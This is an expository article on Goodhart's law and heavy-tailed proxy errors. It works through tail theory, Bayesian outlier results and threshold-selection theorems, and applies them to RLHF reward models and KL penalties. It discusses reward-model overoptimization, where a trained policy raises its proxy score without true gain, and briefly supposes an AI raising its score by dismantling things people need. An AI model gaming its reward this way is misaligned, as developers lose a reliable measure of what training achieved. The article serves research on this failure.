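# Heavy-tailed proxy errors: when optimizing a proxy yields no true gain

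## Proxies, errors and the tails of distributions

A proxy is a score that people optimize in place of the thing they want. For example, a funding agency wants to support good scientists, but nobody has a formula for identifying them, so the agency counts citations. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that proxies become unreliable once people optimize them. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its best-known wording in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is a useful warning, but it doesn't specify which proxies will remain reliable or how much people can optimize them before they fail.

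Theorems about how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount supply part of the missing theory. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of selecting for a high score depends on the probability of extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the same dependence in the training of language models. In the bad cases, the score rises without limit while the true value ends no higher than it began.

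### The score as value plus error

Suppose the agency has one grant and 1,000 applicants. Each applicant has a true value V, which is how good a scientist the agency would judge them to be if it knew everything, and a proxy score U computed from citations. One applicant has V = 3 and U = 3.5. Another has V = 0.2 and U = 9, because every paper in the field cites a software manual they wrote. The agency sees only U, so it funds the second applicant.

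Write X for the error, the proxy minus the true value. It is 0.5 for the better scientist and 8.8 for the manual's author, and for every applicant

U = V + X.

The equation assumes nothing about the world. Subtraction defines X, so the equation would hold just as well if citations had no connection with quality at all, provided U and V share a unit. Assumptions enter with claims about how V and X vary across the applicants. The most demanding one in this literature is that X is independent of V, which many real proxies violate. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the same decomposition as M = G + ξ, for measure, goal and discrepancy.)

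People usually judge a proxy by its correlation with the true value, which doesn't show how often the proxy makes very large errors. If X and V are independent, the correlation between U and V is 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of X divided by the variance of V. An error with a hundredth of the variance of V gives a correlation of 0.995. Because the formula contains only variances, an error that is always small can give the same correlation as one that is usually tiny and very occasionally enormous. An agency that funds only the highest scorer in a large pool effectively selects for the enormous errors.

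### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a random quantity X is the probability P(X > x) as a function of x, for large x. Nair, Wierman and Zwart warn in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* that different fields use the term "heavy-tailed" differently. They compare tails with that of the exponential distribution, which is e^(-cx) for some rate c > 0. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential, meaning that e^(cx) P(X > x) is unbounded as x grows, for every c > 0. Any other distribution is light-tailed, meaning that its tail lies below some multiple of e^(-cx) for some c > 0.

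These definitions concern only the right tail. A proxy that badly underrates a few options has a long left tail, but a search for high scores will pass over those options.

The normal distribution's tail shrinks roughly like e^(-x²/2), which is faster than any exponential, so it is called lighter than exponential. The exponential distribution is also light-tailed, but it falls just outside the class of lighter-than-exponential distributions. This matters because some of the theorems that guarantee a good outcome cover normal errors but not exponential ones.

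Among the standard heavy-tailed distributions, the stretched exponential has the lightest tail, e^(-x^a) for some a between 0 and 1, such as e^(-√x). The lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal, has a heavier tail. The Pareto distribution, which Vilfredo Pareto introduced to describe wealth, is heavier still, with the tail P(X > x) = (m/x)^α for x above a minimum m. A heavy-tailed distribution can have a finite variance. The stretched exponential and the lognormal always do, and the Pareto does when α is above 2.

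The table compares a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, an exponential with mean 1, and a Pareto with minimum 1 and α = 3.

| Distribution | P(X > 5) | P(X > 10) | P(X > 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0000003 | 8 × 10^-24 | about 10^-2174 |
| Exponential | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 4 × 10^-44 |
| Pareto | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

The exponential and the Pareto are almost equally likely to exceed 5, and a few hundred draws from either would include about two values that large. But the Pareto is more than 10^37 times as likely to exceed 100. It also has the smallest variance of the three distributions, 0.75 against 1 for the others, so comparing only their variances would make it seem the least prone to extreme values.

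The distributions also differ in how likely an error above some threshold is to be more than one unit above it. For the normal distribution, an error above 10 has about one chance in 40,000 of being above 11, and the chance keeps falling toward zero at higher thresholds. For the exponential, it is 37% at every threshold. Under a heavy tail, the chance rises with the threshold. For the Pareto in the table, it is 75% at a threshold of 10 and 97% at a threshold of 100.

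Multiplying light-tailed quantities is often enough to produce a heavy tail. Wierman gives an example in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, using two independent exponential quantities of rate c. Their product exceeds x whenever both exceed √x, which has probability e^(-2c√x). That lower bound shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x, so the product is heavy-tailed. Nair and colleagues list many other examples of heavy tails, including city sizes, stock returns and book sales. They also describe a recurring pattern in which researchers using flawed statistics find heavy tails everywhere in a new field and later have to withdraw some of the findings.

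### One large draw or many

The theorems treat a high proxy score as a large sum, V + X, and concern which term made it large. Nair and colleagues introduce the question with a class of about fifty students whose heights add up to more than 310 feet and whose Twitter followers add up to over half a million, when the average user has 700. Both totals are surprisingly high. The likely explanation for the heights is that many students are a little taller than average, while the likely explanation for the followers is that one student is a celebrity and the rest have ordinary followings. A single event can likewise account for most earthquake deaths in a year. Of the roughly 320,000 people whom earthquakes killed worldwide in 2010, about 316,000 died in the Haiti earthquake.

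How two independent draws from the same distribution are likely to share a large total depends on how quickly the distribution's tail falls off. If the draws sum to 10, they may have split the total evenly, 5 and 5, or one draw may have supplied all of it, 10 and 0. For a normal distribution with variance 1, the probability density of a value x is proportional to e^(-x²/2). The even split then has density proportional to e^(-25) and the lopsided one e^(-50), so the even split is about 70 billion times as likely. The density falls so steeply at extreme values that two moderate values are more likely than one extreme value. For a heavy-tailed density proportional to e^(-√x), the even split has density proportional to e^(-4.5) and the lopsided one e^(-3.2), so the lopsided split is almost four times as likely. For a total of 1,000 it is nearly half a million times as likely. With an exponential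 density, which is the boundary case, every split of a given total is equally likely.

Subexponential distributions are the ones for which this dominance by one draw holds in the limit. The definition is that, for two independent draws X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x grows.

The ratio tends to 2 because either of the two draws can exceed x on its own, and in the limit no other way of getting a sum above x matters. For two exponential draws of rate 1, the same ratio is 1 + x, which grows without limit because two moderate draws are far more likely to produce a large sum than a single large draw is. Having a limiting ratio of 2 is a slightly stricter condition than being heavy-tailed. The stretched exponential, lognormal and Pareto distributions all meet it, and heavy-tailed distributions that don't are contrived.

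A proxy score is the sum of a true value and an error, drawn from different distributions. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, a very high score is nearly always a huge error added to an ordinary true value. If the true value has the heavier tail, a very high score is good evidence of a very good option.

### Reward models and KL divergence

This question matters in practice because of language models. A language model can be treated as a policy, which is a probability distribution over outputs. Developers start with a pretrained model, the base policy, and collect people's judgments of its outputs. They train a second network, the reward model, to score outputs by predicting those judgments. They then adjust the policy so that its outputs score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the notation above, U is the reward model's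 score, V is what the developers want from an output, and X is the reward model's error, whether from limited data, the human judges' biases or any other cause.

Developers expect such errors, and the usual precaution is to penalize the policy for moving far from the base policy, near which the reward model learned its job. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy π₀ it is

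KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. In words, it is the average log ratio of the new probability to the old one, with the average taken under the new policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a base policy has only two possible outputs, a plain answer with probability 0.999 and an odd one with probability 0.001. Training raises the odd answer to 0.01 and lowers the plain one to 0.99. The log ratios are log(0.01/0.001) = 2.303 for the odd answer and log(0.99/0.999) = -0.009 for the plain one. The KL divergence from the base policy is therefore 0.01 × 2.303 - 0.99 × 0.009, or about 0.014 nats. It would be 2.8 nats if the policy produced the odd answer half the time, and 6.9 if it produced it every time. Making a rare output ten times as common adds little divergence as long as the output stays rare, because its large log ratio is weighted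 by its small probability. If one of those rare outputs has an extremely high score, a policy can gain a great deal of reward with very little divergence. But if the policy gives any probability to an output that the base policy never produces, the divergence is infinite.

### Three models of optimization

Optimizing a proxy can mean several different things, and the theorems use three of them.

The simplest way to model optimization is to discard every option in the base distribution whose proxy score U is below a threshold t, then track the average true value of the rest, E[V | U ≥ t], as t rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the equivalent operation of keeping the top fraction of options by score and shrinking that fraction toward zero. This models an agent that picks at random among the options it finds acceptable. Kwa and colleagues use it to check that their results are not specific to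 KL divergence.

Developers can use best-of-n sampling in practice. They draw n outputs from the base policy, score them with the reward model and keep the one with the highest score. Optimization gets stronger as n grows. Unlike RLHF, best-of-n sampling leaves the base policy unchanged.

Reward maximization under a KL penalty is what Kwa and colleagues consider the most realistic description of RLHF. The aim is the policy with the largest value of

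E[U] - β · KL(π‖π₀),

where β > 0 sets the price of leaving the base policy and a smaller β means stronger optimization. When a best policy exists, it reweights each output of the base policy in proportion to e^(U/β), an operation known as exponential tilting. In the two-output example, let the plain answer score 0 and the odd one 5. At β = 1 the best policy gives the odd answer 13% of the time, up from 0.1%. Halving β to 0.5 raises that to 96%. The exponential in the weights is one reason why the exponential distribution makes a natural boundary: Nair and colleagues prove that X is heavy-tailed if and only if the average of e^(sX) is infinite for every s > 0.

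In practice, developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. The theorems mostly concern limits, as t or n goes to infinity or β goes to zero. These limits are idealizations, since a model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs and therefore bounded scores.

### The name "catastrophic Goodhart"

Thomas and Kwa use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where strong optimization of the proxy U leaves true value V no higher than no optimization at all. For threshold selection, this means that E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V], the average over the base distribution, as t goes to infinity. As the agency raises its citation threshold, the average quality of the scientists it selects approaches that of scientists chosen at random.

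An obvious objection is that this is not a catastrophe, because optimization only leads back to the starting point. On this view, the word should be reserved for outcomes far worse than average, such as an AI system raising its score by taking apart things people need. The name might even falsely reassure, since a developer could read the theorems as proof that optimizing a bad proxy wastes effort at worst and does no harm.

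Thomas and Kwa reply that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the standard machine-learning term for when a network trained on a new task loses all its skill at an old one. Such a network does no worse than chance at the old task, and the term does not imply a disaster. They add that the base policy may itself be bad. If RLHF produces no more true value than the base policy had, the resulting model is no better aligned than the pretrained one, which is a failure for a developer who was counting on the training. For a system capable of almost anything, a typical draw from the base distribution could itself be disastrous. This second reply is weaker when the base policy is a pretrained model that mostly produces harmless text.

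The developer's reassuring reading is partly right if error and value are independent. A higher V then never makes an option less likely to pass a given threshold, so the options that pass have an average V at least as high as the whole population's. Their average can still peak at moderate selection and then fall back to the population's average as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang would count that fall as harm. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when further optimization is useless for the goal, "strong" when it damages the goal, and "catastrophic" in the worst case, when the goal's average falls to minus infinity. Their example of the catastrophic case requires an error whose tail depends on the goal. Dependence can also cause milder losses. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a case in which optimization drives a nonnegative goal to zero, below its starting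 average, while the error grows without limit.

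## What one extreme measurement tells you: the Bayesian results

Suppose the funding agency picks one applicant at random and finds a citation score far above anything it expected. Before it saw the score, its beliefs about the applicant's quality matched the distribution of V across all applicants, which statisticians call the prior. The score U = u turns the prior into a posterior. If V and X are independent, the posterior density of each possible quality v is proportional to

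p(v) · f(u - v),

where p is the prior density of V and f is the density of the error. The first factor measures how common that quality is, and the second how common an error of the size needed to produce the score is. The agency's best estimate of V is the posterior mean, E[V | U = u]. Statisticians have studied its behavior at very large u since the 1960s, as a problem about outliers.

### Normal errors

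Let V and X be normal with mean 0 and variances σ² and τ². Up to a constant, the log of the posterior density is

-v²/(2σ²) - (u - v)²/(2τ²).

This is quadratic in v, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean lies where the slope is zero, at v/σ² = (u - v)/τ². Solving for v gives

E[V | U = u] = u · σ²/(σ² + τ²).

The agency should therefore discount every score by the same fraction, a correction known as shrinkage. If the variances are equal, a score of 4 gives an expected quality of 2, and a score of 100 gives 50. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of V, the expected quality is only a tenth of the score. But however noisy the proxy is, expected quality always rises with the score, without limit.

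### A Cauchy error

Now suppose V is standard normal and the error has a Cauchy distribution, with density f(x) = 1/(π(1 + x²)). Half of all errors lie between -1 and 1, but the probability of an error above x shrinks only like 1/(πx) for large x, so slowly that the error has no mean.

There is a shortcut to the posterior mean. Write φ for the standard normal density and m for the density of U, which is m(u) = ∫ φ(u - x) f(x) dx. The slope of φ at v is -vφ(v), so differentiating m gives

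m′(u) = -∫ (u - x) φ(u - x) f(x) dx.

Here u - x is the true value, which makes the integral equal to m(u) times the posterior mean of V. Dividing by m(u) gives

E[V | U = u] = -(d/du) log m(u).

This holds for any independent error, as long as V is standard normal. It is a version of Tweedie's formula, which statisticians usually use when the error, rather than V, is normal. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how geneticists use the standard version to correct effect sizes that look large partly because of selection. When V and the error are both standard normal, U has variance 2, so log m(u) is -u²/4 plus a constant and the estimate is u/2, as before.

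With the Cauchy error, m(u) approaches 1/(πu²) for large u. Its log is -2 log u plus a constant, so the estimate approaches 2/u.

| Score u | Estimate of V, standard normal error | Estimate of V, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

The estimate peaks at about 0.75, for a score near 2.5, and then falls back toward the prior mean of 0. At u = 10, an ordinary applicant (V = 0) with an error of 10 is about 70,000 times as likely as an applicant with V = 5 and an error of 5. The estimate stays slightly above 0 because an error of 9 is a little more common than an error of 10.

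A more accurate proxy delays the fall in the estimate but does not prevent it. If every Cauchy error were a hundredth as large, the estimate would follow the score closely up to about 3, then drop to about 0.5 at a score of 5 and 0.2 at a score of 10. At high scores u, the estimate would still approach 2/u, because rescaling the error multiplies its far tail by a constant, which disappears when we differentiate the log of the tail.

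The same identity gives the limit for other errors. For a Pareto error with exponent α, the estimate approaches (α + 1)/u, so it falls to zero even when the error's variance is finite. For an error density proportional to e^(-√x), it approaches 1/(2√u), which declines much more slowly. An exponential error of rate c is again the boundary case, where the estimate levels off at c.

### Outlier rejection in statistics

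*Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti, who observed in 1961 that a posterior can disregard an outlier. In 1968 Dennis Lindley suggested replacing normal distributions with heavy-tailed ones to protect an analysis from anomalous data. In 1973 Philip Dawid proved conditions under which this works, and in 1979 Anthony O'Hagan gave conditions that are easier to check.

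By Dawid's theorem, the posterior tends to the prior as u grows if three conditions hold. First, the error density f must flatten far out, so that f(x + h)/f(x) tends to 1 for every fixed h as x grows. Second, f must not rise again by more than a constant factor at still larger x. Third, the prior must be light enough that k(V) has a finite average under it, where k(v) is the largest value of f(x - v)/f(x) over all x.

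Dividing the posterior's formula by f(u), which doesn't depend on v, shows why these conditions suffice. The result is p(v) · f(u - v)/f(u). For any fixed v, flatness makes the ratio approach 1 as u grows, leaving only the prior. The ratio is enormous for v near u, but the condition on k ensures that the prior gives those values too little probability to matter. For a Cauchy error, k(v) grows like v², so any prior with finite variance satisfies this condition. The posterior mean also converges if |V|k(V) has a finite average, which is true for a normal prior. Normal errors fail the flatness condition because f(x + 1)/f(x) tends to 0, and exponential errors fail it because the ratio is always e^(-c).

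Desgagné and Angers (2007), in *Conflicting information and location parameter inference*, replaced the condition on k with a direct comparison of tails. Given some regularity in the error's tail, it is enough that p(v)/f(v) tends to 0. Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, extended the theory to subexponential distributions.

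For a statistician, this kind of rejection is desirable. A normal model can concentrate the posterior in a region that none of the information supports (*Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions*, 2015). If quality V and the error are both standard normal, a score of 10 gives a posterior centered on V = 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, although V = 5 requires both a five-sigma applicant and a five-sigma error. If the score of 10 is a typing mistake, a heavy-tailed error model keeps it from spoiling the analysis. The agency is worse off because it was looking for high scores, and the highest ones contain almost no information about quality.

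If V instead has the heavier tail, as with a Cauchy V and a standard normal error, the estimate at a large score u is about u - 2/u, or 9.8 at a score of 10. In this example, the agency should take an extreme score almost at face value. Cook (2010), in *Asymptotic results for Normal-Cauchy model*, proved limiting results for this case when the observer averages several measurements.

When V and X have the same heavy-tailed distribution, the estimate of V is u/2 by symmetry, just as it is for two identical normals. But a large heavy-tailed total usually comes almost entirely from one large draw. If V and X are both Cauchy and the score is 100, V is probably close to either 0 or 100, and we can't tell which from a single measurement.

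Desgagné and Angers show that with more measurements, the posterior can reject conflicting sources. If the prior and all n measurements have the same heavy tails, it can reject up to n/2 sources, rounded down, even if they all err in the same direction. In one of their examples, a portfolio manager combines a prior belief about tomorrow's stock return with forecasts from ten experts. Five of the experts could be wildly wrong without pulling the manager's final estimate toward their forecasts.

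Measurements carry more weight when they agree. If a density's tail falls like x^(-c), O'Hagan called c its credence, and Andrade and O'Hagan show that the credences of agreeing observations add up. A Cauchy density falls like x^(-2), so its credence is 2. If V's density falls like x^(-5), the posterior rejects one or two extreme Cauchy measurements, but three that agree have a combined credence of 6 and outweigh the prior. The measurements' errors must be independent, so scoring an applicant twice from the same citation database doesn't add credence, because the second score repeats the first one's error.

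The effect of an extreme score also depends on how the error enters the measurement. Andrade and O'Hagan consider measurements that multiply the unknown quantity by a random factor, so the size of the error depends on the true value, v. If the factor has a Pareto tail with exponent α, and the prior's tail is sufficiently lighter, the agency's posterior tends to the prior reweighted in proportion to v^α as the score grows, rather than to the prior itself. For an exponential prior with mean 1 and α = 3, the estimate tends to 4 instead of returning to 1, so the agency only partly rejects the score.

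O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, reviewed fifty years of these theorems and concluded that the results don't begin to cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use.

### Choosing by noisy estimates

Statisticians usually treat an extreme observation as a nuisance. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, brought the same behavior into discussions of choosing among options using noisy estimates. In the essay's example, a director oversees 2,000 randomized trials of health interventions. The interventions' true qualities follow a standard normal distribution, and each trial adds standard normal noise, so the director's best estimate of an intervention's quality is half its measured result. The trials are still unbiased in the usual sense, since repeated trials of one intervention would average out to its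 quality. They are not unbiased in a second sense, which Neyman distinguishes in a comment on the essay, because the average quality of interventions with a given result does not generally equal that result.

Neyman then gives half of the trials noise with a standard deviation of 3. If the director knows which trials these are, the expected quality of an intervention in one of them is a tenth of its score, so a score of 10 implies an expected quality of 1. If the director doesn't know, a high score is also evidence that the trial was a noisy one. In that case, expected quality rises to about 0.64 at a score of 2.6 and dips to about 0.52 at 4.5. It rises again after that because no trial's noise has a standard deviation above 3, so a high enough score is still evidence of quality.

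In the essay's last model, the director knows only that the noise level follows a lognormal distribution. Expected quality now peaks at 0.57, at a score of about 2.8, and only falls as scores rise further. No result could raise an intervention's expected quality into the top quarter. The noise in each trial is normal, but the tail is heavy because the director doesn't know how large the noise is. People using a proxy often don't know this either.

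Real medical trials may be closer to the opposite case. One reader replied to Neyman that a Cauchy distribution fits more than 20,000 standardized effects in the Cochrane database of medical research. If that is the right prior and the trial noise is normal, researchers should shrink small effects heavily and very large ones hardly at all.

### From one observation to an optimizer

All of these results concern what to believe after one observation, whereas an optimizer chooses which observations occur. Senn (2008) discusses a result known as Dawid's selection paradox, in which picking the largest observation leaves the posterior unchanged. An applicant with a score of 10 has the same expected quality whether the agency measured nobody else or picked the highest of a thousand. The winner of a large pool is likely to have been lucky, but the posterior already accounts for luck, provided that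 the agency has the right prior and error distribution.

Selection changes how often each score comes up. The true value an optimizer obtains is an average of E[V | U = u], weighted by how often it reaches each score u, and the Bayesian theorems don't give those weights. An agency that funds everyone above a threshold gets the average over all scores above it. An agency that knows the Cauchy curve could ignore the highest scores and fund applicants who score near 2.5, for an expected quality of about 0.75.

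Even this averaging assumes that the optimizer distinguishes options only by their scores. Training might find some high-scoring outputs more easily than others with the same score. E[V | U = u] in the base distribution will overestimate the average V that training achieves at that score if the easily found outputs are worse than average for it, and underestimate it if they are better.

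## Selecting everything that scores above a threshold

Suppose the agency funds every applicant with a score of at least t. An applicant with true value v then passes if the error is at least t - v. If V and X are independent, the density of true value among the funded applicants is therefore proportional to

p(v) · P(X ≥ t - v).

The threshold t appears only in the second factor, the chance that an applicant with true value v passes. Selection works to the extent that this chance rises with v. With a standard normal V and a Cauchy error, that chance barely rises when t is large, because an error above 100 is almost as common as an error above 99. The average V of the funded applicants is close to 1/t for large t, so it is about 0.01 at a threshold of 100.

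Thomas and Kwa proved two general theorems about this average in a 2023 forum post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, and Kwa and colleagues restated them in their 2024 paper. One gives conditions under which the average returns to E[V], and the other gives conditions under which it grows without limit.

### Heavy-tailed error

The theorem for heavy-tailed error has four conditions:

- X and V are independent.
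- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- For some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows.

Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t → ∞. The proof also assumes that V has a density, which the authors think is unnecessary. The error does not need a density or a mean, so the theorem covers Cauchy-distributed errors.

The last condition requires V's tail to be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. Any V with an upper bound satisfies it. If V and the error X are Pareto with exponents α_V and α_X, α_V must exceed α_X by more than 1. For stretched exponentials, a much smaller difference is enough. If the error has the tail e^(-√t) and V has the same distribution at half the scale, V's tail is e^(-√(2t)), and the ratio of V's tail to the error's shrinks faster than any power of 1/t.

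### The proof in four ranges

Dividing the passing chance by P(X > t) doesn't affect the average, and it gives a function that equals 1 at v = 0:

Q(v) = P(X > t - v) / P(X > t).

The average V of the selected options is then

E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ v p(v) Q(v) dv / ∫ p(v) Q(v) dv.

If Q were 1 everywhere, this would be E[V]. The proof has to show that the contribution from values of v where Q is far from 1 vanishes as t grows. Kwa and colleagues divide the possible values of V into four ranges, with boundaries at -h, h and t - h, where h is a function of t that grows without limit, but slowly enough that P(X > t - h) / P(X > t) tends to 1. Every subexponential error has such a function. For a Pareto error, h = √t works.

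- **V below -h.** Such values are rare to begin with, and Q is below 1 for them, so selection makes them rarer still. Because V has a finite mean, their contribution to the average vanishes as h grows.
- **V between -h and h.** The error's tail is so flat over this range that Q is close to 1 throughout. Selection leaves the distribution of V here almost unchanged, and the contribution tends to E[V].
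- **V between h and t - h.** The error must then also exceed h, so V and X share the total between them. Under a subexponential error, and with V's tail lighter by a factor of t, the probability of this sharing becomes negligible even compared with P(X > t)/t. V is less than t here, so multiplying by its value still leaves a contribution that vanishes.
- **V above t - h.** Here V supplies nearly all of the score by itself. Compared with a large error, this has a relative probability of about P(V > t) / P(X > t), but each case adds about t to the total. The contribution is therefore about t · P(V > t) / P(X > t), which the last condition of the theorem sends to zero.

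The same bounds show that the denominator tends to 1, which completes the proof.

Suppose that V and the error X are Pareto with minimum 1 and exponents 5 and 3, respectively. The mean of V is 1.25. At a threshold of 100, take h = 10. More than 99.9% of the selected applicants have V below 10. About one in 10,000 has V above 90, and these applicants raise the average V by about 0.013. The average V over everyone selected is 1.27.

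| Threshold t | Average V of those selected |
|---|---|
| 2 (everyone) | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 1.27 |

Moderate selection is useful here, but most of the gain is gone by a threshold of 100.

The exceptional applicants also explain why p has to exceed 1. If V's exponent is 3.5 instead of 5, its tail is lighter than the error's by a factor of only √t. At a threshold of 10,000, about 99% of the selected applicants owe their scores to huge errors and have ordinary true values. The other 1% have true values around 10,000 or more, which raises the average true value to about 140. That average is about 14 at a threshold of 100, and it grows without limit, like √t, even though the typical grant recipient is no better than a random applicant. An agency that can fund thousands of people might be content with that, but one with a single grant would nearly always give it to someone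 with an ordinary true value.

With a factor of exactly t, the average settles somewhat above E[V], because the growing value of the exceptional applicants just balances their growing rarity. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* notes that a factor slightly smaller than t^p, such as t(log t)², is enough for the proof.

### Light-tailed error

The companion theorem assumes that X and V are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and that

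P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit. The condition on X means that an error above a high threshold almost never exceeds it by a whole unit. Normal errors satisfy this condition, and so do bounded errors if we count the ratio as zero beyond the bound. V can have any kind of tail, even one far lighter than the error's.

To prove this, choose any target c and compare the options with V below c to those with V above c + 1. To pass the threshold, an option below c needs an error above t - c, while an option above c + 1 can pass with an error one unit smaller. Among the options that pass, the ratio of the low group to the high group is therefore at most

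[P(X > t - c) / P(X > t - c - 1)] · [1 / P(V > c + 1)].

The first factor tends to zero by assumption, and the second is fixed and finite because V has no upper bound. So the low group's share of the selection tends to zero as t grows. Extremely low values of V in that group can't keep the average down, because under independence a higher V never makes passing less likely. The average therefore eventually exceeds any choice of c, which means it grows without bound.

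If V and the error are both standard normal and the target is 3, the second factor is about 30,000, because only about one option in 30,000 has V above 4. At a threshold of 20, the first factor is about 6 in 100 million. Multiplying the two gives about 0.002, so for every thousand options that pass with V above 4, at most about two pass with V below 3.

The average V of the selected options can grow very slowly if V's tail is much lighter than the error's. With a normal error and a V whose tail falls off as e^(-v⁴), options that score above 1,000 have an average V of only about 6. Nearly all of their score is error, but their average V still grows without limit as the threshold rises.

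The condition on X is slightly stricter than having a tail lighter than exponential, because it also rules out tails that fall in widely spaced jumps. Suppose the error can only be 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with probabilities proportional to e^(-x²/10), and V is standard normal. At a threshold a little below 1,024, most options that pass have an error of 1,024 and an ordinary V. At a threshold of 1,434, the most likely way to pass is an error of 1,024 with a V of 410, because an error of 2,048 is even less likely. As the threshold rises, the average V has no limit, because it keeps returning to near zero between higher and higher peaks. The proof still works when the jumps are smaller. For example, if the error takes only even values, the proof uses steps of two units instead of one.

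### The switch at the exponential

The family of tails e^(-x^c) includes both kinds of error, and its behavior switches at c = 1. At a high threshold t, one extra unit of V multiplies an option's chance of passing by about

e^(c · t^(c-1)).

When c is above 1, this advantage grows with t. For c = 2, needing an error of 9 instead of 10 makes passing about 180 million times as likely. When c is below 1, the advantage shrinks toward zero. For c = 1/2, needing an error of 99 instead of 100 makes passing only 5% more likely, and at a threshold of 10,000 the advantage is 0.5%.

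This is the same switch as the one between even and lopsided splits of a large total. When c is below 1 and V has a smaller scale than X, a large total is most likely to come entirely from X, and increasingly so as the total grows.

When c is just below 1, the average V of the selected options returns to E[V] so slowly that the return may never matter. With a standard normal V and an error tail of e^(-x^0.9), that average is about 0.9/t^0.1, which is still 0.57 at a threshold of 100 and 0.23 at a threshold of a million. Fewer than one option in 10^27 passes even the threshold of 100, so no realistic search would come near the limit that the theorem correctly describes.

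If the error is exponential with rate λ, each extra unit of V multiplies an option's chance of passing the threshold by e^λ, whatever the threshold. Once the threshold t is high, the selected options have a density proportional to p(v) · e^(λv), which no longer depends on t. Raising the threshold further therefore stops helping, provided that V's tail is lighter than the error's. If V is standard normal, its average levels off at λ, as the estimate from a single score did. If V is exponential with mean 1/2 and the error is exponential with mean 1, the average of V doubles to 1. If V is exponential with a mean at least as large as the error's, the factor e^(λv) cancels or outweighs the decay of V's tail, and the average grows without limit.

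When the error X is heavy-tailed but V has a still heavier tail, the theorem for heavy tails can be applied with V and X swapped. If V is subexponential and the error's tail is lighter by a factor of t^p with p > 1, the average error among the options that pass approaches E[X], its average without selection, as t grows. Their average V is therefore at least about t - E[X], so they are nearly as good as their scores suggest.

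### Correlation among the top scorers

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mainly track a different quantity, the correlation between V and U among the options that pass, as selection becomes stricter. They call Goodhart's law "weak" if this correlation becomes zero and "strong" if it becomes negative.

Among options that pass the threshold t, the sign of the relationship between score and true value V depends on how far errors overshoot the minimum needed to pass. An option with true value v needs an error of at least t - v, and its score exceeds t by the overshoot. Options with higher V have a lower minimum. For normal errors, the average overshoot shrinks as the minimum rises, so options with higher V score higher on average. For exponential errors, the average overshoot is the same for every minimum, and scores above the threshold carry no information about V.

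An option with true value v passes a threshold t only if its error is at least t - v. A Pareto error with exponent α exceeds that minimum by (t - v)/(α - 1) on average, so the overshoot grows in proportion to the minimum. Take α = 3 and a threshold of 10. An option with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and the average error among such options that pass is 15, for a score of 15. An option with V = 1 needs an error of at least 9, and the average is 13.5, for a score of 14.5. The worse option therefore has the higher expected score given that both passed, which makes the correlation between value and score negative among the options that pass. Raising the threshold can then do harm, because it removes the options just above the old threshold, which tend to be better than those far above it.

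**Exponential error with a bounded goal.** If V is uniform on [0, 1] and the error is exponential with rate λ, the correlation is exactly zero once the threshold reaches 1. The average V of the selected options is constant from there on, at

1/(1 - e^(-λ)) - 1/λ.

For an average error of 0.1, the plateau is 0.90. The agency reaches it when it selects the top 10%, and being more selective makes no difference. For an average error of 1, the plateau is 0.58, barely above the mean of 0.5 without selection.

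When both the error and the goal V are normal, the correlation between score and V among the selected options tends to zero, but very slowly. For a standard normal V and an error with standard deviation s, it is approximately √(1 + s²)/(s·t) at a high threshold t. If s = 1, the correlation is 0.71 over the whole population, 0.30 among the top 1% and 0.19 among the top one in a million. The average V of the selected options still rises, from 1.9 among the top 1% to 3.5 among the top one in a million. The correlation falls because the scores in a very select group are close together, so differences between them predict little of the variation in V. A correlation near zero therefore does not prove that selection has stopped working.

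**Power-law error with a bounded goal.** Let V be uniform on [0, 1] again, and let the error be Pareto with minimum m = 0.01 and exponent 3. For any threshold t above 1 + m, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formulas give an average V of t/(2t - 1) among the selected items.

| Threshold t | Share selected | Average V of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.515 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 0.915 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 1.006 | 0.9% | 0.991 |
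| 1.1 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 in 2.7 million | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 in 850 million | 0.53 |

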